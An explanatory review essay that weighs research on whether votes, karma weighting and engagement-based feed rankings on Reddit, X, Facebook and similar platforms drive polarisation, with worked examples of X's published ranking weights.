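In the models above, simulated people follow simple numerical rules and can't react to the wording of a post. Researchers have therefore begun to use large language models, the software behind chatbots, to play the users. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a simple platform where these simulated users could post, repost and follow one another. Partisan clusters formed, a few accounts gained most of the influence, and polarised voices received extra attention. Six proposed remedies, including a chronological feed, brought modest improvements at best. The results suggest that reposting and following may be enough to cause some of the problems that people blame on more elaborate ranking software.

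*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) tested recommendations more directly. In the main experiment, 100 agents discussed remote work. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and every agent who received it reported an updated opinion. Without recommendations, the post reached only its author's direct connections, about five agents on average.

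The recommender either sent each post to four additional agents or added 200 permanent connections before the discussion began. It chose agents who shared connections with the author and, under one of its two rules, also favoured those with similar opinions. The researchers measured polarisation as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if half the agents are at each end of the scale.

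Polarisation ended at 0.64 without recommendations and was between 0.05 and 0.12 higher with them. But the recommendations also nearly doubled the number of posts agents read. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run with recommendations once its agents had read as many posts as agents in the runs without them, and the increase shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. Part of the original effect therefore came from agents reading more posts rather than from how the recommendations chose readers. The study didn't test random recommendations, so it can't show how much of the remaining increase came from matching similar agents.

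The agents also behaved in ways that could inflate polarisation. After reading a post from the opposing side, they moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the language model. If people do this less often, the simulation will exaggerate how much people polarise. The agents also did not remember earlier posts and always read what the recommender sent them. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues say it is still an open question how far such simulations reflect human behaviour.

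In a Tech Policy Press interview, *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg describes this kind of modelling as giving agents rules based on what is known about people and seeing what happens to the whole system. It can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce polarisation. It can also show which assumption matters most, as when Germano and colleagues made everyone equally likely to share. It can't show that the assumptions are true or how large the effect is on a real platform.

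We can't tell which model is right from the fact that a country has become more polarised, because several models predict that outcome for different reasons. But they differ on what should reduce polarisation. If Germano and colleagues are right, giving less weight to likes and shares should make what people read less extreme. If the main cause is the sorting that Törnberg describes, reordering the same posts should achieve much less, because people would still have the same distant allies.

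## Do votes make dominant opinions more dominant?

A comment may have many upvotes because it is good, or partly because early upvotes attracted later ones. Researchers can separate these explanations by adding votes at random, but not just by watching a forum. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran such an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, which they couldn't name for legal reasons. Over five months, according to MIT News, they randomly started 101,281 comments with a false upvote, a false downvote or neither.

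The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than if the researchers had left it alone. If 50 of every 1,000 readers would normally upvote a comment, for example, 66 would do so after a false upvote. The effect accumulated, and these comments finished with scores 25 per cent higher on average than comments the researchers had left alone.

Some people followed false downvotes with more downvotes, while others corrected them with upvotes. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two effects cancelled out, so final scores were about the same as those of untouched comments.

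False votes in either direction also made people more likely to vote, but Taylor reports little evidence that false upvotes raised scores by attracting people who upvote more readily. Instead, the same kinds of users gave a larger share of upvotes than before, which suggests that some of them judged the comment differently.

These results show herding, which means voting for something because others already have, but they don't show polarisation. The researchers placed their false votes at random, whatever a comment said, and measured how people rated comments, not what they thought about the issues or about their opponents. Someone who upvotes a comment about taxes because others did may not have changed their view of taxes. Herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news.

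Herding can still amplify the majority if the majority casts most of the early votes. Suppose that 60 per cent of a forum holds view A and 40 per cent holds view B, and that without herding each A comment would get 60 upvotes and each B comment 40. If 60 per cent of A comments and 40 per cent of B comments get an upvote from their first reader, and that upvote raises a comment's final score by 25 per cent, A comments gain 15 per cent on average and finish with 69 votes, while B comments gain 10 per cent and finish with 44. The majority's share of votes rises only from 60 to 61 per cent. Imitation may therefore matter much less than position, since the same split of opinion became an 86/14 split in votes in the earlier example of two ranked posts, where most readers saw only the top post.

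### The same experiment on Reddit

Muchnik and colleagues used a site that listed comments by time, so a false vote could not move a comment up or down. Votes can affect position on Reddit, where Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment from September 2013 to January 2014, described in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same with new comments on a post that was rising quickly. Four days later, the researchers recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

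| | News site, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 101,281 | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Effect of a false upvote on the final score | +25% | +11% | No significant change |
| Effect of a false downvote on the final score | No lasting change | −5% | −37% |

The upvote effect appeared again for posts, but the correction of false downvotes did not. Averages are unstable in these data because a few posts and comments get thousands of votes while most get hardly any. The result for upvoted comments also depended on the statistical test, and one test found an increase.

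Reddit's ranking may explain why nobody corrected the downvotes. A downvoted comment moves down the thread, and Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so fewer people saw it and could upvote it. Munroe's argument that mistakes correct themselves is therefore weaker for comments ranked too low than for those ranked too high.

Later research supports the basic finding. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) cites studies from 2018 and 2023 in which earlier votes strongly influenced later ones. It also notes that several existing methods can't separate herding from the advantage of a good position. The Reddit experiment has the same problem because each false vote changed both the score people saw and where they saw it.

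Voters may not notice how other people's votes influence them. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

### Who keeps quiet

Votes can only rank comments that someone has written. According to the spiral of silence theory, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of disapproval, which makes their view look rarer and silences more people. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) tested the first part of this theory on Reddit. They asked members of twelve political communities about subjects such as abortion, affirmative action and military spending. For each subject, people chose the view they agreed with, estimated whether most of the community shared it, and said how likely they were to post it or to upvote someone else's comment expressing it.

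Respondents said they would probably post 27.9 per cent of the views they thought most members did not share, and about half of those they thought most members did share (the paper gives both 47.2 and 52.8 per cent). The gap was smaller for upvotes, at 65.4 per cent for perceived minority views and 83.0 per cent for perceived majority views. Respondents held all these views themselves, so the upvote figures don't show how people treat opinions they reject.

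If everyone in the 60/40 forum judged the balance of opinion correctly and behaved this way, the majority would write between 72 and 74 per cent of the comments before anyone had voted on them. Something similar may happen on r/politics, a large community for American political news. Zhao and colleagues found that 58.6 per cent of its active members called themselves liberal, while 74.4 per cent of the content shared there leaned liberal. But liberals may post more links for other reasons.

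The final analysis covered 439 answers from only 58 people, who reported what they would do in an imagined situation. After the researchers allowed for differences such as how often people normally post, the posting gap remained clear, but the upvote gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The survey also can't show that votes cause the silence. People may fear insults or removal by moderators as much as downvotes, and respondents were less willing to post minority views in communities whose moderators removed more posts.

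Voting may even give a quiet minority some influence. When people were unwilling to post a minority view, they would still upvote it 53 per cent of the time. Upvotes on Reddit are anonymous, so one person willing to write the comment could get upvotes from many people who would not write it themselves.

### What happens to authors after a downvote

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) found that commenters wrote more after receiving downvotes, which is evidence against the idea that downvotes silence people. The study covered 42 million comments and 140 million votes on CNN, the right-wing news site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. It paired commenters who had similar histories and whose comments were of similar quality but had received very different votes.

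Commenters posted about 30 per cent more often after a poorly received comment and about 20 per cent more often after a well-received one. Those who got no votes posted about 15 per cent less often and were the most likely to leave. Poorly received commenters also then wrote worse comments and downvoted other people more during the following week.

A comment counted as "poorly received" if its share of upvotes was in the bottom quarter for its site, which included comments with 73 per cent upvotes on CNN and 96 per cent on Breitbart. Many of these commenters had more supporters than critics. The measure of quality is also open to doubt, because the researchers used software trained on past votes to predict which wording people upvote. A commenter who responded to criticism by stating an unpopular view more bluntly might therefore count as writing worse. However, the software's scores agreed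 moderately with those of people who judged a small sample of comments without seeing the votes.

The study matched similar authors but didn't assign votes at random, so other differences between the authors could explain part of the result. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that downvotes drive dissenters away. Being ignored may discourage them more than downvotes do, and people are more likely to ignore minority comments if a ranking puts them near the bottom.

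A more recent experiment examined who takes part in online discussion. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities, where they discussed 20 political topics over four weeks. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse* reports that people who found the discussion toxic, disrespectful or polarised tended to stay silent. But among those who did write, people with the same impressions wrote more, as did those who thought their own opinion was further from the group's.

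This fits better with a spiral that silences most dissenters, leaving a few determined ones who write a great deal, than with one that silences them all. Those few may be angrier or more extreme than the dissenters who keep quiet, which could give readers a false impression of the minority.

Participants in the Reddit experiment who received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to write the next day, and wrote more. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that users wrote more after a good reception, but even more after a bad one. The two studies conflict only if downvoted participants in the Reddit experiment wrote less than ignored ones. The researchers didn't assign these votes at random, and people who write popular comments may be keener to return anyway.

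The researchers did vary payment at random. Offering $2 for each day with at least one serious comment brought in more of the silent members, but a small group still wrote most of the comments. Fear of votes is therefore probably not the only reason members stay silent.

Dissenting comments that people do see can change their opinions and increase engagement with the post. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) randomly varied the comments beneath a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million Americans. Compared with no comments, opposing comments increased reactions, further comments and clicks on links by 15 to 43 per cent, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation. A ranking can therefore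 affect people's opinions by hiding some comments. But the extra reactions might also raise the criticised post in the ranking, as new comments did on r/popular.

### When communities hide the buttons

Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes? Downvotes? No Votes?*, found that political discussions on Reddit were worse without votes. They used software to classify 155 million comments from 55 political communities between 2010 and 2018. Nine of these communities had changed which voting buttons members could see, and the researchers compared each with a similar community that had kept both buttons.

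The study compared three styles of argument. Deliberative comments give facts and reasons. Civic comments appeal to a shared identity and call for specific action. Demagogic comments rely on emotion, unsupported claims and attacks on people or groups. When communities hid only the downvote button, deliberative and civic comments became more common and demagogic comments less common. On r/politics, for instance, the share of comments with unsupported arguments fell from 11 to 9 per cent. When communities later hid the upvote button as well, demagogic comments increased. On r/Conservative, the share with demagogic arguments rose from 13 to 16 per cent.

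Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues don't claim that the buttons caused these changes. Moderators chose when to hide the buttons, sometimes because members were misusing them, and a community in trouble may change in other ways at the same time. The results also concern how people argue, not which opinions prevail, and a forum where everyone agrees can be polite and full of facts. Still, the results give reason to doubt that removing votes altogether would improve political discussion, and they suggest that upvotes and downvotes have different effects.

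### Later reviewers who disagree

Some people respond to a dominant opinion by contradicting it. Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization*, studied 16,454 popular books on Amazon with at least 20 ratings each. Customers could see the average rating before they added their own. Ratings fell by about 0.4 stars between the first and the twentieth, whereas herding should have kept them high. On the film site IMDB, the study covered ratings that came with a written comment. Ratings of badly rated films gradually rose. Ratings of highly rated films seemed to fall, but that change could have been chance.

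Wu and Huberman suggest that people take the trouble to write a review when it will make a difference. If n people have already rated a book, a new rating changes the average by:

change = |new rating − current average| / (n + 1)

After 99 five-star reviews, another five-star review leaves the average unchanged, while a one-star review lowers it by 0.04 stars. A critic therefore has more reason to write a review than someone who agrees with the crowd.

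This explanation should apply less to votes, because voting takes almost no effort. Wu and Huberman report strong group polarisation on Jyte, a site where people could agree or disagree with any claim in one click. Even on Amazon, where critical reviewers were adding variety, customers generally marked high ratings as more helpful than low ones. Many forums combine writing and voting, so people who disagree may write replies that the majority then votes down.

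Wu and Huberman point out that later reviewers may also have had different tastes from earlier ones, so perhaps nobody changed their mind about a book. A book review is not much like a political argument, where people can be insulted for disagreeing with the majority.

### Newcomers and the 2016 election

If voting gradually made people more extreme, long-standing Reddit members should have moved towards the political edges. Waller and Anderson (2021), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, looked for this change in 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018. They placed about 10,000 communities on a left-to-right scale according to which other communities their members commented in, ignoring what the comments said. A community that shared many members with r/Conservative, for example, would score further to the right.

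They then measured how far the average political comment was from the centre of the scale, in standard deviations. From 2012 to 2015 this distance stayed between 1.08 and 1.28. It rose sharply during 2016 and reached 1.86 in November, the month of Donald Trump's election. The share of political comments posted in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8 per cent in January 2015 to 24.8 per cent at the peak.

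Newcomers to political discussion made 38 per cent of the political comments in 2016 but accounted for about 54 per cent of that year's increase in polarisation. The increase was 2.17 times what it would have been if they had arrived no more polarised than the average in 2015. All of it came from the right. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T computer scientists uncover the driver of recent political polarization on Reddit*, one example was r/The_Donald, a community of Trump supporters founded in 2015, which stayed near the far right of the scale as it grew.

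Few existing members moved far. Before 2016, between 1.9 and 3.3 per cent of active users moved at least one standard deviation towards either end within a year, and this share peaked at 11.3 per cent in November 2016. Groups of users who joined in different years moved at the same time, as one would expect if the election had affected them all. People who had spent longer on Reddit were no more polarised than others.

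This is good evidence against the idea that Reddit slowly radicalised its members by moving them from moderate communities to extreme ones. It is also evidence about votes in particular, because Reddit had very little personalised ranking during those years. But Waller and Anderson tracked only where people commented, so they would have missed anyone who became much more extreme, or started hating the other party, without leaving r/politics. Voting might also have made communities such as r/The_Donald more uniform and therefore more attractive to newcomers. They couldn't test this because they didn't compare communities with different voting systems.

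### The dispute over karma-weighted votes

Unlike LessWrong and the EA Forum, none of these experiments gave some people stronger votes than others. Members of the EA Forum have argued for years about whether unequal votes make groupthink worse. In *Poll: Should people with more forum karma have more powerful votes?*, Howard (2025) worries that people with popular views, who earn karma more easily, will use their stronger votes to upvote posts they agree with. Dissenting posts would then lose visibility, and their authors might stop writing.

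Other critics object to treating karma as a sign of good judgement. A comment on *Please don't vote brigade* argues that the system confuses popularity on one forum with expertise. An outside expert who has just joined has a weak vote and relies on established members for visibility, though they may not appreciate an unfamiliar view. The problem may be worst for comments, since far fewer people vote on them than on posts. As *revisiting the karma system* points out, one or two strong votes can make a comment stand out to skimming readers, or sink one that most voters liked.

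Defenders of the system say karma is an imperfect but useful record of who has contributed good work. They say stronger votes for experienced members keep standards high with little need for moderators, and stop trolls, fake accounts and crowds of newcomers from taking over when a scandal attracts attention. On most sites, they argue, whoever turns up for a popular thread decides the result. They also say well-argued posts against the forum's usual views still do well, and the members with the most karma disagree with one another and include some of the movement's sharpest critics. When a member complained in the comments on *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders, another replied that LessWrong, whose software the forum uses, is meant to be something like a walled garden.

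Part of the disagreement is about how quickly a majority's advantage grows. If 67 members form one faction and 33 form another, and each faction upvotes only its own comments, equal votes give the larger faction's comments about twice as much karma. If voting power rose in proportion to karma, they would then get four times as much, then eight. But voting power actually rises far more slowly. Members with 10,000 karma have strong votes worth 9 points, compared with 8 points for members with 5,000, so the larger faction's advantage would grow only from about 2.0 to 2.3 times. Runaway growth is therefore unlikely among established members. The gap in voting power between them and newcomers is much larger, and it matters most if the two groups hold different opinions.

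No published experiment appears to have compared weighted and equal votes on the same forum, or on similar forums chosen at random. Many current members like the system, but this is weak evidence in its favour because those who disliked it most may have left. One member suggested running a section of the forum without votes as a control group. An easier check would be to recount old votes at equal strength and see which posts and comments would have ranked differently, although this wouldn't show what people would have written if they had expected fairer treatment.

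## Do personalised feeds favour divisive posts?

On a forum, votes that people have already cast decide the order of posts. A personalised feed has to rank posts for a reader who hasn't reacted to any of them yet, so it works from predictions. For each post, software estimates the chance that this particular reader will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, based on how people have behaved in the past. It then multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

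score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a reply × weight of a reply) + …

The feed puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. A model trained on users' behaviour estimates how likely a user is to react to a post in each way, and the company decides how much each kind of reaction counts towards the score. A feed could therefore favour divisive posts because people react to them more, or because the company gives more weight to the kinds of reaction they attract.

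### The weights Twitter published

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, became the first major social media platform to publish its ranking formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media tools, lists the weights as they stood that April. The table applies five of them to two imaginary posts, a photograph of a garden and an insult aimed at a political party, using invented chances of each type of engagement.

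| Predicted reaction | Weight | Garden: chance | Garden: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.5% | 0.375 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
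| Total | | | 0.129 | | 0.565 |

The reader is five times as likely to like the garden post, but the insulting post scores more than four times as high because the reader is likely to argue with it. The formula does not distinguish angry replies from friendly ones.

Anger doesn't always help a post, though. Clicking "not interested" on the insult pushes such posts down, and that click carries a large weight. If the chance of negative feedback on the insult rose from 0.5 to 1.1 per cent, it would rank below the garden post. Reports had an even larger negative weight, −369. The 2023 formula therefore favoured posts that people wanted to argue with over those they wanted removed.

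The weights multiply the predicted chance of each reaction, not the number of replies a post has received. In the garden example, the reader is 20 times as likely to like the post as to reply, so the two reactions add similar amounts to its score. Commentators often say that a reply was worth 27 likes, but that is only the ratio of the two weights (13.5 to 0.5). Early readings of the weights also differ. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives a reply 27 times the weight of a repost rather than 13.5 times, perhaps because Twitter revised the file soon after releasing it.

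### What X has published since

Outsiders could not use Twitter's 2023 code release to work out why a particular person saw a particular tweet. As the Knight First Amendment Institute explained, the predictions come from trained models, which Twitter could not publish without exposing users' data. Twitter also withheld other parts of the system and, according to Social Media Today, did not keep the code up to date, although its owner, Elon Musk, had promised it would.

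X published the code of a new ranking system in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A single large neural network, built on the same design as X's chatbot Grok, now predicts users' reactions to posts. A post's score is still a weighted combination of those predictions, as xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the release did little to help anyone understand how X works.

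On 13 August, X then released the weights it was using, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that code, counts about sixty predicted reactions. A like still had a weight of 0.5, but a reply now had 5 and copying a post's link had 20. The weight on "not interested" was −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's thread tracking X's releases.

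These changes can reverse the earlier result. If we count only likes, replies and negative feedback, the garden post scores 0.04 and the insult scores 0.18 under the 2023 weights. Under the August 2026 weights, the garden post scores 0.03 and the insult scores slightly below zero. These scores use invented probabilities and leave out most of the sixty reactions, but they show how much can depend on the weights.

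X makes an exception for friends, meaning users who follow each other. It adds 15 to the reply weight for a friend's original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. By the same arithmetic, a friend's insult would score 0.59 and a friend's garden post 0.11. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, nevertheless says in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that this change cut "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger, by an order of magnitude, and that predicted replies had been its largest cause. This could be true if conversations with friends displaced arguments with strangers. But it is a former executive's account, not a published test, and Bier's description of a "15x boost" doesn't match the code, where the weight rises fourfold.

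X has kept adjusting the system. By late 2026, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had −55.72, according to Mick. X had also started labelling posts designed to attract replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies will not count towards such a post's rank. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the penalty was active.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

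In January 2018, five years before Twitter published its formula, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". It would show more posts that got friends and relatives talking and fewer articles and videos that people consumed passively. According to internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal and reported in 2021, a like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the points based on how the people involved were connected.

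Facebook's own researchers concluded that the change had harmful side effects. According to the Journal, they warned in memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also reported that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people.

The Washington Post reported on further documents about the angry-face reaction, which for a time counted five times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that posts attracting this reaction were more likely than others to contain misinformation or toxic material. The company cut the reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. The Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and violent content and were as active as before.

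The documents are informative because Facebook could test changes on its own users and outsiders could not. But they are a leaked selection, and the memos about political parties rely partly on what the parties told Facebook. The company replied that partisan divisions had been growing long before it existed. That fairly answers the claim that the 2018 change caused America's divisions, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that the new weights favoured angry posts.

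### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

Outsiders can still compare what a platform ranks highly with what its users would have seen otherwise. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before Twitter published its weights. A browser extension temporarily hid each person's page and recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from the person's chronological feed.

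Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed together in random order. They said how angry the author seemed, whether a political tweet attacked the other side, and how the tweet made them feel. Because the researchers compared two feeds for the same person, differences between the people who use each feed can't explain the results.

Sixty-two per cent of the political tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards their author's political opponents, compared with 38 per cent. The ranking increased anger by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and by 0.75 among political ones. Hostility to opponents and the strength of a tweet's political leaning each rose by 0.24. The results were similar when the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, judge the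 tweets instead of participants, so the finding doesn't depend on participants seeing hostility where there was none.

After reading tweets from the ranked feed, participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the opposing party and slightly better, by 0.08, about their own. They also felt angrier, more anxious, sadder and happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less upset, because they assumed Twitter would want them to come back. These were reactions to single tweets and may not have lasted.

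Almost four in ten political tweets in the chronological feed were hostile to the other side, so the ranking added to hostility that people were already getting from accounts they followed. The comparison may understate the effect of ranking, since people sometimes follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and users may have learnt to write the kind of tweets it promotes. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had to consider every tweet instead of scrolling past the dull ones.

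### Posts that clash with readers' values

Users may not want to see a post even if it isn't hostile. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined whether X promotes posts that fit what its users care about. The 715 American users they recruited in September and October 2024 matched the national population on ethnicity, gender and party. Each person reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model identified the values expressed in each post.

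The researchers then checked whether the values that ranked high for a person also ranked high in the posts. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts the user follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What X's ranking promotes from those accounts | −0.23 | −0.04 |
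| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's ranking tended to promote the posts from those accounts that fitted users' values less well. Across all users, the correlation was modestly negative (−0.15). When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation stayed about the same for Democrats (−0.20) but became slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The evidence that the ranking conflicts with users' values is therefore good for Democrats but weak for Republicans.

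They propose that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they sometimes reply to a post because it annoys them. If the ranking weights replies heavily, the process in the worked example from 2023 repeats. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts will see more of them, argue again, and see still more.

The idea is plausible, and Bier's admission about angry replies supports it, but the study doesn't establish it. The data on users' own reactions cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of reactions, which would be about 65 replies, split between two parties. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the mechanism causally.

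At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. X's ranking promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others. If it did this for everyone, whatever they replied to, it would suit Republicans better than Democrats. Other researchers have also found that X's feed favours conservative content. Epstein told 404 Media that the party gap may exist because X has more right-wing content overall, or because Democrats are more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

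A separate audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), also found a party gap in toxic posts. Left-leaning users' ranked feeds contained 80 per cent more toxic content than their chronological feeds, while right-leaning users' feeds showed no significant difference. Toxicity is closer to a measure of divisiveness than Epstein's measure is, because a polite post in praise of tradition may clash with a reader's values without making anyone angry.

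The university's publicity makes a broader claim than the paper. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper's figures, however, likes and reposts go mainly to posts that match people's values, and replies are the exception. If the proposed explanation is right, the problem is that replies had a large weight despite being uncommon. X has since changed the reply weight, so the 2024 figures may not describe the current feed.

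### Is the feed only giving people what they choose?

Defenders of engagement-based ranking can answer that nobody forces people to reply to insults, and that a feed based on what people do may show them what they really want, whatever they tell researchers. Economists often trust behaviour over survey answers because people may give answers that make them look good.

Some evidence supports this defence. Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. Participants in the 2023 audit also said they wanted to see the ranked feed's tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets by 0.18 standard deviations, and political tweets were where the ranking most increased anger.

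A reply is also usually a less clear sign of preference than a like. Someone who writes "this is a lie" under a post was provoked by it, but may not want to see more like it. The defence also leaves out the company's choice of weights. In the example of the garden and the insult, changing the weights changed the order of the two posts, even though the reader's likely behaviour stayed the same.

Even users' enjoyment can be a poor measure of how well recommendations serve them. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. Its discussion gives the example of someone tempted by a sensational political opinion piece who would ideally read even-handed reporting. The results suggest that she would be more likely to read the opinion piece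 if the software recommended it, and would enjoy it more. But she would feel that her time was less well spent and be less willing to pay for the service or use it again, which a company that measured only clicks would miss.

Milli and colleagues tested an alternative feed based on what people say they want. Participants had answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. For each person, the researchers picked the ten tweets with the best answers from the roughly twenty collected, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's feed, and they made people happier.

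Much of the improvement, however, came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own party. The new feed contained about as many attacks on the opposing party as before. Twitter's ranking had raised opponents' share of political tweets from 11 per cent in the chronological feed to 16 per cent. Ranking by stated preference might therefore reinforce echo chambers. It also did not significantly improve how participants felt about either party after reading, compared with Twitter's ranking.

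People evidently don't want all the hostility that engagement-based ranking gives them, but they do seem content with some of it when it is aimed at their opponents, so it is hard to blame impulsive clicking alone. Earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced the amount of content from people's own groups. People's preference for their own political side may be more deliberate than their preference for their own race or religion.

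The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked half for engagement. Some participants might have welcomed a civil tweet from the other party if there had been one. In a further version, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the extra exposure to participants' own side.

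## Do recommendations cut people off from opposing views or lead them to extremes?

Facebook users see much more from their own political side than from the other. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed the feeds of American adults in the summer of 2020. For the median user, 50.4 per cent of what they saw came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 per cent came from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning.

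These figures classify posts by their source rather than their content. Facebook's software gave each user a political score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. A conservative user's holiday photographs would therefore count as like-minded content for a conservative friend. Only 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw was about politics.

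Few Facebook users were in anything like Pariser's filter bubble. About one in five got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and slightly more got less than a quarter. The pattern was much the same for people who used Facebook every day. But about two thirds of users got less than a quarter of their posts from opposing sources.

None of this evidence shows how much the ranking contributed. People tend to have friends who share their politics, so even a chronological feed would show them more posts from their own side.

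### Friends, ranking and clicks

Researchers separate these causes by comparing three sets of posts: everything shared by a user's friends, pages and groups, the posts that appeared in the user's feed, and the posts the user clicked on. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) made this comparison for 10.1 million users over six months. People's friends and their own clicks filtered out more opposing news than the ranking did. Messing later acknowledged that this conclusion did not account for the software that suggests new friends, which influences who is in a person's network.

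In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. The political news that liberals and conservatives could have seen was already rather different. The news they saw differed more, and the news they engaged with differed most. A substantial part of the news also had an exclusively conservative audience.

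The second step, from what people could have seen to what they saw, measures ranking, and its result depends on whether one counts whole websites or single pages as outlets. The team's segregation index is 0 if liberals and conservatives all visit the same outlets and 1 if they visit entirely different ones. Suppose each side sees only its own side's material, half of it on YouTube and half on partisan news sites. The index is 1 if we count pages, but only 0.5 if we count websites, because both sides visit YouTube. If the ranking then drops all the YouTube links, the website index rises to 1, although each side still sees only its own material.

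In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Messing (2023) objected that González-Bailón and colleagues found higher segregation after Facebook's ranking when they counted whole websites, but no meaningful difference overall when they counted single pages. In a longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing suggests that links to mixed sites such as YouTube may simply do worse in the ranking.

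González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure hides opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in news shared by friends and pages but greatly reduced it in news shared in groups. They also pointed out that the set of news items with an almost entirely conservative audience grew after ranking, whichever way they counted.

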